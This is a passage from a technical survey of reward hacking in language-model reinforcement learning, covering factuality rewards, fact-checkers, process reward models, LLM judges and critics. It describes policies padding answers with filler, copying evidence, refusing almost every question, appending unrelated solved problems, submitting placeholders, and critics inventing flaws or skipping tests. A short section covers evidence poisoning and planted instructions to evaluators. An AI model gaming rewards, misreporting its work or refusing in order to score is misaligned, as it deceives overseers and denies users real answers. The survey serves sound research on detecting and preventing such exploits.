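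### Five factuality methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train models on answers scored in advance, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results in its original setup.

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each one. They tested the resulting models on 1,817 short questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. The table shows some of the results. TruthfulQA consists of short questions that invite common misconceptions.

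| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall, but two did on biographies after a language model had filtered out irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was significantly higher, but its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, far less than its published improvement.

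Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if it is true but does not address the prompt. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the FactGRPO reward rose with the amount of filler. Across the methods that write long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other requests. Those drops are upper limits, because human labellers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

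These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but they don't show that training on the reward produced more of it. FactGRPO's 36% is the lowest among the methods with long answers, which range up to 46%. The untrained model also lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on the other requests when the filter removed irrelevant claims. Language models already write filler before this training, and the reward does little to discourage it.

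The FactGRPO run was also short. It lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The original developers reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, whereas Amatya and colleagues saw a rise from 35.8% to 36.9%. In a full-length run, the model might learn to produce more true facts or to rely more on filler to raise its reward, and one short run per method is not enough to tell which.

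### Saying less, or nothing

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy is right with probability $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

This is more than 1 only if $p$ is above two-thirds. On any harder question, the policy earns more by refusing.

Whether the model learned this strategy depended on its starting point and the learning rate. KnowRL begins with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates prepared examples. Amatya and colleagues did four runs that either skipped this stage or used the higher learning rate in the released code, and in all four, refusals reached 97% to 100% by the last fifth of training. In a fifth run, with the supervised stage and the lower learning rate from the original paper, refusals stayed at about 0.2%.

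The model's low propensity to refuse offers a partial explanation. The supervised stage had cut refusals on 300 test questions from 22.7% to 3.7%, so reinforcement learning started with fewer refusals to reward. This reduction did not prevent the collapse at the higher learning rate.

Refusals can also make a test score misleading. On 500 difficult factual questions, the released KnowRL model had an accuracy of 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the original model, in line with the published gain. But accuracy was calculated only on the questions each model attempted, and the refusal rate had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model got 9 of 449 attempted questions right, and the trained one got 2 of 35.

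Supervised training can shorten answers before reinforcement learning begins. The average length of FAITH's biographies fell from 274 words to 3 during its supervised stage, which used the short reference answers from question-answering datasets. It was still 3 after reinforcement learning. FAITH's reward model accepts an answer if the reference contains it, so a one-word answer can be rewarded.

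### Copying the evidence

When a system answers from retrieved passages, a policy can get a fact-checker's approval by copying a sentence from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured the extent of this behaviour when a single fact-checking model provides the whole reward. The model estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence of the answer, and the reward is the share of sentences it accepts.

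Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that the policy copies, $s_c$ the acceptance rate for copied sentences and $s_a$ the rate for sentences that the policy writes itself. Then the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one collection of human-labeled answers, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the models' own sentences but only 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, increasing the copied share from 40% to 90% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.97, even though the policy's own sentences are no more reliable.

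Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. They also tried two common defences, penalties for drifting from the starting model and for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts after seeing only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is a score for including the expected short answers.

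| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

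Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum while the answers lost much of their content. Each penalty blocked one easy way to earn the reward and left the others open. The drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copy penalty, the policy refused most questions.

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. As a result, a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it, and a good sentence is penalized if the answer is poor overall. Among sentences from the untrained models whose likelihood it would have changed, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of well-supported original ones, and 58.8% of empty ones.

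Pham and colleagues' remedy scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the policy wrote it, the question alone doesn't establish it, and the passages support it. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the others in the group of answers, so copied and empty sentences always rank last. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%. The models also wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Human readers compared 75 pairs of answers, preferring the new answer in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied.

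The test for copying looks for matching runs of words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. Pham and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to copy just below the threshold. But they trained models of up to 9 billion parameters, and a stronger policy or a longer run might learn to exploit the test. The method also discourages refusals when the passages do not contain the answer.

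Crude text matching can reward extra text as well as copied text. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a component trained to choose among candidate answers. Its training labels counted an answer as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in it, and the component came to prefer long answers that listed several names. Under a stricter matching rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2. The component was trained on labelled examples rather than with reinforcement learning, so this is evidence of a flaw in the matching rule but doesn't show how quickly a policy would discover it.

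### Agents that collect their own evidence

Some rewards check a research agent's answer against what it found in its own searches, so the policy influences both sides of the comparison. For example, the precision score in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares a customer-support agent's claims with evidence from the agent's own search history.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a medical agent of this type with a composite reward. One part, $r_{\text{base}}$, measures similarity to a reference answer and also rewards length up to a limit. The fact-checker's verdicts multiply it:

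$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + \text{format penalty}$$

Here $\phi$ is an average over the answer's claims. A supported claim counts as 1, an unsettled one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each weighted by the checker's confidence. If the checker is fully confident that four of an answer's five claims are supported and one is contradicted, then $\phi = (4-1.5)/5 = 0.5$, and the multiplier is 1.5. Deleting the contradicted claim raises the multiplier to 2, and so does deleting everything except one supported claim.

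With GPT-4o mini as the fact-checker, the policy found a series of shortcuts:

1. Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters. Ji and colleagues added the format penalty for very short answers, and the average recovered to 216.
2. The agent stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A bonus of 0.1 for searching brought the rate back to 96.6%, but answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
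3. After Ji and colleagues limited the number of searches and checks, the policy switched to Chinese, which the English-language checking prompt did not handle. An instruction to answer in English ended this.

The second shortcut is consistent with the formula. If an agent retrieves nothing, the fact-checker has no passage that could contradict its claims, and the formula does not penalize claims left unsettled.

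A fact-checker can also fail by leaving too many claims unsettled. Another version of the system used a medical language model that labelled at least 97% of claims as unsettled, so $\phi$ was near zero for every answer and the policy had nothing to learn from. One cause was a limit that cut the retrieved passages to a sentence or two. When Ji and colleagues raised this limit, the share of supported claims rose from 0% to 35.7%.

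They had the best results with a small classifier that judged 54.0% of claims to be supported, against 86.1% for GPT-4o mini, and they argue that a moderate signal is safer than a strong one. The evidence for this general rule is thin, and less persuasive than the sequence of shortcuts they describe. The two versions scored 0.600 and 0.591 on similarity to doctors' answers, a difference that could be noise, and each was run only once. With a different policy, the same classifier judged 85.3% of claims to be supported, yet training did not end in the same collapse.

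Leaving the evidence out of the reward also has drawbacks. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that search agents rewarded only for their final answers reasoned less faithfully from what they had retrieved, and did worse on the task, than agents also rewarded for faithfulness.

### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that partial credit makes factuality rewards easy to exploit. Its alternative, binary retrieval-augmented reward, uses a retriever to select passages relevant to the answer and a single verifier to check the whole answer against them. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

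Filler earns nothing under this rule. An additional true claim cannot raise the reward above 1 or make up for a false claim elsewhere. Chen and colleagues compared the binary reward with one based on VeriScore, using the model Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
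| AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The model trained on VeriScore drifted towards true but irrelevant facts and broad statements that hardly anyone would dispute. The model trained on the binary reward kept its chat quality. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6, which is the best evidence that it was dropping errors and not just writing less.

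But the binary reward can also be exploited. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 12 claims is free of errors 54% of the time, and one with 4 claims 81% of the time. Shorter answers therefore earn more on average, and "I don't know" always earns the full reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this exploit. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty to a third of its usual strength in one comparison, the policy produced brief, uninformative answers and its chat score fell. As a further safeguard, they stopped training if the score on any general test dropped by more than 10%.

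On short questions, the policy used refusals selectively. It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it was as accurate as before training. This is useful caution, unlike the collapse in KnowRL, although both reward functions give credit for refusing.

The verifier only checks whether the passages contradict a claim, so a false claim passes if they do not mention its subject. Chen and colleagues gathered up to ten web pages for each prompt before training, using a reference answer as the search query. Those pages are likely to cover the obvious points but less likely to cover an unusual claim that the policy invents.

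An independent comparison is less favourable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with each reward and averaged the results on five tests of long answers. The binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 65.8 and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 60.6 to 59.7, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 68.1. On all four models, the average scores from the two rewards were within one point of each other.

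Luo and colleagues used a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, so a model that becomes more accurate by writing less gains little. Their results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, but suggest that the binary reward's advantage depends on how much one values completeness. Chen and colleagues showed that the binary reward resists filler, but their own test with a weaker drift penalty shows that it can still be gamed in other ways.

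### Citations as a target

Research agents usually have to cite their sources, and developers often reward them for doing it well. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $F_1$ measures the quality of the citations' content and $R_{\text{format}}$ their structure. If both terms run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing can still earn 0.4. One of the grading prompts also describes a fully supported statement as almost identical to the cited text, which gives the policy the same incentive to copy that Pham and colleagues studied. The opposite error is possible too. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) warns that formatting mistakes can distort citation rewards and hide how well a model actually reasoned.

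Evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents fake their citations is indirect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points across twelve models, and 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more.

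Longer answers do not explain all of this. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an answer of similar length, or by 12.6 points more in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis. He also trained a scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the later-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because those models cited more.

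A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore favour these models. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and a model that only follows instructions would also produce more citations on request. He had predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, such as on questions about obscure sources, but that pattern did not appear. He concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation.

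Developers can rule out invented sources by limiting what the agent can cite. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), the agent must choose a paper that it has already retrieved and that appears in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic publications. The agent can still cite a real paper that does not support the claim. Its reward depends on choosing the paper that the original author cited, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for good support.

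### Poisoned evidence

In evidence poisoning, an outside attacker controls part of the corpus, the documents that the retriever searches. The attacker might publish web pages that repeat a false claim, or edit an existing page, so that the fact-checker finds apparent support. The attacker can also plant instructions to the evaluator in such a page, which is a form of prompt injection. Evidence poisoning differs from reward hacking because a policy in training normally controls its answer and perhaps its searches, but not what other people have published.

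Poisoning can still change what the policy learns. In the heat-pump example, suppose the fact-checker accepts a certain false claim 10% of the time, and an attacker's pages raise that to 60%. The policy then receives about six times as many rewards per step for the claim, without changing its behavior. Training makes the claim more common, and the trained model may keep repeating it after the pages are gone.

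A policy has some of the attacker's power when it can influence which documents the fact-checker receives. The agent in Ji and colleagues' experiment could do this directly, because its own searches supplied the evidence. If the web already contains a page that supports a false claim, such an agent only has to find it. The policy in Chen and colleagues' system has less influence, because it cannot add to the pages gathered before training. But the retriever picks passages by similarity to the answer, so the answer's wording affects which ones the verifier receives.

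A policy can poison the evidence in the full sense only if it can write to something the fact-checker later treats as a source. An agent might have write access to a shared wiki, a project folder or a website that accepts posts. Its answers might also enter the corpus by accident, if a developer publishes them and a search engine indexes the pages.

GRPO directly rewards planting a false page when the page raises the score of the attempt that wrote it more than the scores of other attempts at the same question, so write access alone is not enough. Suppose one of eight attempts plants a false page in a corpus that all eight share. That attempt gains no advantage over the others if the page raises every score equally or only helps answers to later questions. It could gain one if, for instance, each attempt had a private workspace and the fact-checker read files from it. Separate workspaces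 prevent attempts from contaminating one another, but they protect the evidence only if the fact-checker also ignores files that the policy has written.

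## Exploiting critics and step-by-step checkers

While a fact-checker compares an answer with outside sources, a critic or process reward model (PRM) checks the answer itself for gaps in the argument or mistakes in calculation, often without a reference answer. Its judgment therefore depends on how the policy presents its work, including how it divides a solution into steps and how much it writes.

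### From comments and step scores to a reward

A critic produces text, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. In the heat-pump pipeline, the judge reads the critic's objections and lowers the score if they seem serious. Another approach scores a critique by the revision it leads to. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a second model revise its response after reading the critique, then had a judge score the whole exchange. A reward based only on the revised text would credit critics whose advice the second model had ignored, while one based only on the critique would credit sound advice that the second model could not carry out.

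Some PRMs output only a number for each step of a solution. Generative PRMs mark each step as correct or incorrect, often with a written explanation, and finish with an overall verdict. When the PRM gives only step scores, the training program needs a rule to combine them, and each rule leaves the policy a different shortcut. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8:

| Rule | Reward | A shortcut it leaves open |
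|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.8 | Finish with a convincing step |
| Lowest step | 0.2 | Leave out anything that might be wrong |
| Average | 0.7 | Add easy steps |

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied two families of openly available PRMs. Skywork's PRMs estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so they used the last score, which reflects the whole solution. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score.

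### Three exploits of step rewards

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, using a generative PRM that had no answer key. The PRM was the only learned evaluator, so the experiment does not test a full pipeline. *ScalePRM* tried several reward formulas, and the policy found three ways to exploit them.

The simplest formula gave a reward of 1 if the PRM's overall verdict was "correct". The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the right answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. An evaluator that gave an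 overall verdict without marking each solution step also failed, but not until about training step 400.

A format check stopped this exploit by setting the reward to zero unless the response contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. The same type of PRM was useless as a reward without the check, but with it the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the answer key.

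The second exploit was to split the work into many trivial steps. It appeared when Rahman and colleagues added credit for individual steps:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number the PRM marks as correct, and $y$ is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failed solution has 10 steps, of which 8 are correct. It earns $0.4 \times 8/10 = 0.32$. If the policy splits the 8 correct steps into 28 smaller ones and leaves the two errors unchanged, it earns $0.4 \times 28/30 = 0.37$.

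When every solution in a group fails, their rewards differ only in step credit, and GRPO magnifies even this small gain, as it did the small brevity bonus in Li and colleagues' experiment.

In one case, the policy's solution to a problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. Both versions reached the right answer, but the later one used separate steps for remarks such as explanations of the notation. This formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

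Another formula reinforced only the correct steps of successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of failed ones. It gave the best accuracy on three of the tests, 44.0% compared with 41.1% for training on the overall verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the PRM marked few steps in the very long ones as incorrect.

The third exploit was to collapse a whole solution into one step. It arose under a reward formula from an earlier system, RL Tango, that gives each step $+1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if incorrect, where $K$ is the number of steps. The training program subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group from each step's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Each word's advantage includes the resulting values for its own step and every later one.

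If a group contains two entirely correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten, the average over the 11 steps is $2/11$, or about 0.18.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Total reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each step after subtracting the average | +0.82 | −0.08 |
| Total after subtracting the average | +0.82 | −0.82 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.26, turns the totals into +3.2 and −3.2. The formula weights this part by 0.2, so the first step of the ten-step solution receives −0.63 even though nothing in it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to dividing by the number of steps. But in this example, that division alone leaves the two solutions equal, and subtracting a common average then penalises the longer one.

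The policy packed entire solutions into one step. The PRM still checked the text in parts, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough to earn the reward for a perfect single-step solution.

### How robust are process reward models?

In a March 2026 study, Tiwari and colleagues tested PRMs in three ways, with increasing pressure on the model. They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. A good PRM's score should stay the same when an edit changes only the wording and fall sharply when an edit makes the solution wrong. The table shows the average score changes for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

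| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were insensitive to changes of style, as they should be, but they responded inconsistently to errors. Their weak response to a missing or unrelated question resembles the flaw behind the appended-problem exploit, where the evaluator failed to identify which problem the policy was supposed to solve. The study is unclear about which model handles unrelated questions better, because its text and charts show Skywork ahead while its averages show the reverse, with Qwen ahead.

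Next, Tiwari and colleagues searched for adversarial tokens, strings of text chosen to raise the score of a wrong solution. The search used the PRM's internal gradients, which a policy in training does not have. They optimised each string on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and tested it on eight from AIME 2025.

| PRM | Score before | Score with 100 added tokens |
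|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The strings that inflated the small Skywork model's scores were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's rewards were harder to inflate because its reward is the lowest step score, so raising one step's score does not help if another falls.

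The last test used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM supplying the whole reward. With the small Skywork model as the PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen as the PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

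Qwen's PRM had resisted the adversarial tokens, yet it failed faster and more completely in training. Using the lowest step score as the reward may explain both results. Adding text can't raise that score unless it changes how the PRM scores the other steps, but leaving steps out can. A solution reduced to an opening sentence with no mathematics, for example, has no errors to lower its score. A test that only adds text to solutions would miss this exploit.

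To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on AIME 2025 problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% may come from content that the PRM scores highly even when the reasoning is no better. Accuracy on the training problems stayed very low, which makes this more plausible.

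Rephrasing had barely affected scores in the first test, although that test used the larger Skywork model. The policy may have found phrasings that are rare in ordinary solutions and that affect the PRM's scores unusually strongly. If so, the fact that style barely affects a PRM's scores on ordinary text is weak evidence of how it will behave as a reward.

The AIME problems used in the training test were far too hard for such a small policy, so it produced almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Rahman and colleagues used a stronger policy, a larger PRM and a format check, and accuracy improved. Together, the two studies show that a PRM can work as a reward, but that its score alone is not enough to tell whether it is working.

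### When the judge does the policy's work

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question from a published paper. A judge compared the model's idea with the paper's abstract, which the model could not see, and gave a reward of 1 if the central method matched and 0 otherwise.

In one run, the policy began submitting empty placeholders such as "... your answer here ...". The judge's input included the question and the abstract. In its reasoning, the judge filled in the missing idea, matched it to the abstract, and gave a reward of 1. The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed steeply to nearly 1.0 by epoch 11. From the reward curve alone, this would have looked like a breakthrough. The researchers discovered the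 exploit by reading samples that had earned full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge.

The policy may have found placeholders easily, because its published instructions include a template with bracketed text where the idea should go, and language models often copy templates by mistake. Once the judge accepted a few placeholders, training could make them more frequent.

The system's final reward comes from a debate among three copies of one large model. Two act as analysts, breaking the idea and the abstract into their main components and arguing over whether they match. The third acts as an evaluator, which reads the debate and decides. The instructions now require the analysts to end the discussion if the idea is only a placeholder, and forbid them to invent one. Salimi and colleagues do not state which version of the judge the policy had exploited, so the episode is not evidence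 that this final design failed.

They tested judges on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. The examples came from the training runs and included hacked ones. Precision is the share of accepted ideas that were valid, and recall is the share of valid ideas that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

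The precision of 1.00 rests on few cases. The published recall and accuracy imply that about 56 of the ideas were valid and that the final judge accepted about 17. Even if none of those 17 was a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as about 16% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Salimi and colleagues also used these examples to choose among more than 50 versions of the judge's instructions, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

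Adding more agents did not reliably help. An earlier design had a moderator, an analyst, a critic and an evaluator. Removing the moderator raised precision to 0.977 but lowered recall to 0.205, and removing the analyst cut precision to 0.780. Designs with many critics and analysts tended to reject valid ideas.

There is some evidence that the policy learned something useful from the final reward. On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas at 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model. Part of that gain may come from selection, because the trained model generated ten ideas per question and submitted the one it selected as most novel.

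### Critics that game their own training

Developers often train critics with reinforcement learning too, which makes the critic a policy that can learn to exploit whatever scores its critiques.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts had scored the training proofs. The verifier's reward was

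$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the expert's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format. Nothing in this formula depends on the flaws that the verifier describes. If a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its third paragraph, the verifier can invent an error in the first paragraph, give the proof 0, and collect the full reward.

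The solution was meta-verification, in which another model checks the critique:

1. Shao and colleagues trained a first verifier using the formula above.
2. Experts read its critiques and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the flaws were real and justified the score.
3. The researchers used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists faults in the critique, and grades it.
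4. They resumed training the verifier, with the meta-verifier's grade multiplying the reward: $R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$, where $R_{\text{score}}$ is the term $1-|s'-s|$ from before.
5. They also trained the verifier on the experts' grades of critiques, so that one model could do both jobs.

Before the meta-verifier was added, a critique that invented a flaw but gave the right score earned $1 \times 1 = 1$. If the meta-verifier detects the invented flaw and grades the critique 0, the critique now earns $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, the same as under a veto.

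The average grade for critiques of proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so this is a rise in the training reward, not an independent measurement. The starting grade of 0.85 also suggests that many critiques invented nothing.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. With extensive repeated checking, the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to the mathematical experts who assessed its proofs. These results are good evidence that the whole system produces sound proofs, but they do not show how much meta-verification contributed.

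*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a code judge called Arbiter that learned a different shortcut. Arbiter was trained to decide whether a program correctly solves a competition problem, and it could write and run its own tests. In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether its verdict was right, and 85% of the training programs were incorrect. A judge could therefore be right 85% of the time by rejecting every program without running anything.

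As the judge's reward rose, the average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of attempts that used no tools grew from 45% to more than 70%. Accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, so the higher reward did not reflect better judging.

Deng and colleagues changed the reward so that rejecting a program pays well only with evidence. Except for programs that do not compile, Arbiter must supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The training system runs the program on that input and checks the output against a reference solution. For a program that is actually wrong, the rewards add up as follows:

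| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Supplies code that generates a test input | 0.05 |
| The input follows the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

After training with this reward, Arbiter found working counterexamples for 62.7% of wrong programs, up from 40.6%, and its verdict accuracy on a new test set rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

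Accepting a correct program receives a reward of 1.00 with no evidence, because no single test can prove that a program always works. This leaves an incentive to guess. Suppose Arbiter has found no counterexample and the program has a probability $p$ of being correct. Accepting it gives an average reward of $p$, while rejecting it with a legal but harmless input gives at most about $0.2(1-p)$. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one-sixth, even if the program is probably wrong.

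In an intermediate version of Arbiter, 22% of the programs it accepted on harder problems were wrong. A penalty for false acceptances reduced this to 19%, but also reduced the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final model. They used Arbiter to select and revise programs, not to train a policy, so nobody has yet measured how a policy would exploit these false acceptances.

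### Does checking the checker solve the problem?

The argument for adding another checker is that confirming a subtle gap someone has pointed out in a ten-page proof is much easier than finding it. Shao and colleagues make this argument and add that language models need less training data to learn meta-verification. If each level's task is easier than the one below, the checks can become more reliable even when the same model performs all of them. The chain can also end in a check that doesn't rely on learned judgment. For example, whether Arbiter's counterexamples break the program doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is.

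However, repeating the original check may work better than reviewing it. Rahman and colleagues compared three ways of preparing training data for their PRM. With a single verification, the resulting PRM scored 63.9 on a test of finding errors in solutions. Having the verifying model critique and correct its own verification raised the score to 65.8. Taking a majority vote on each step across 16 verifications instead raised it to 67.5, but used far more computation.

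The opposing argument is that a learned meta-verifier is one more model with blind spots, and the critic now trains against it. If crude invented errors no longer earn reward, the critic may learn to invent more plausible ones. The risk grows when the critic and meta-verifier share a model, as they do in DeepSeekMath-V2, because whatever misleads one may mislead the other. Agreement between models offers little protection if training can produce it. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a policy for matching the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. This worked at first, but after 150 steps the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

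Meta-verification also does little to stop a critic from missing real flaws, which is the error that benefits a policy most. It instead penalises the critic for reporting flaws that don't exist. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the critiques' grades improved but the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same, so there is no sign that the verifier missed fewer bad proofs.

Missed flaws can also corrupt the training labels. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human experts who had been labelling proofs. It generated several critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every reported flaw. If no reported flaw survived the vote, the proof was labelled 1, meaning correct. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks, but give no figures. If every critique missed a certain type of flaw, proofs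 with that flaw would be labelled correct in the next round's data, and the verifier would be trained to keep accepting them.

The critic in the heat-pump pipeline has the same limitation. If it objects that an answer ignores running costs, a second model can read the answer and confirm or reject the objection. But if the critic doesn't object to a false claim, the second model has no objection to review and could catch the error only by examining the answer from scratch.

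## Exploiting answer matchers, tests and proof checkers

Some components check the policy's work against a fixed standard, whereas a critic relies only on its own judgment. A matcher compares the final answer with a known correct one, a test suite runs the policy's program on chosen inputs, and a proof checker examines every inference in a formal proof. Persuasion has little effect on these checks, so developers often let one of them set the whole reward. Policies can still get undeserved reward from them, usually by exploiting something other than the exact part of the check.

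### How matchers compare answers

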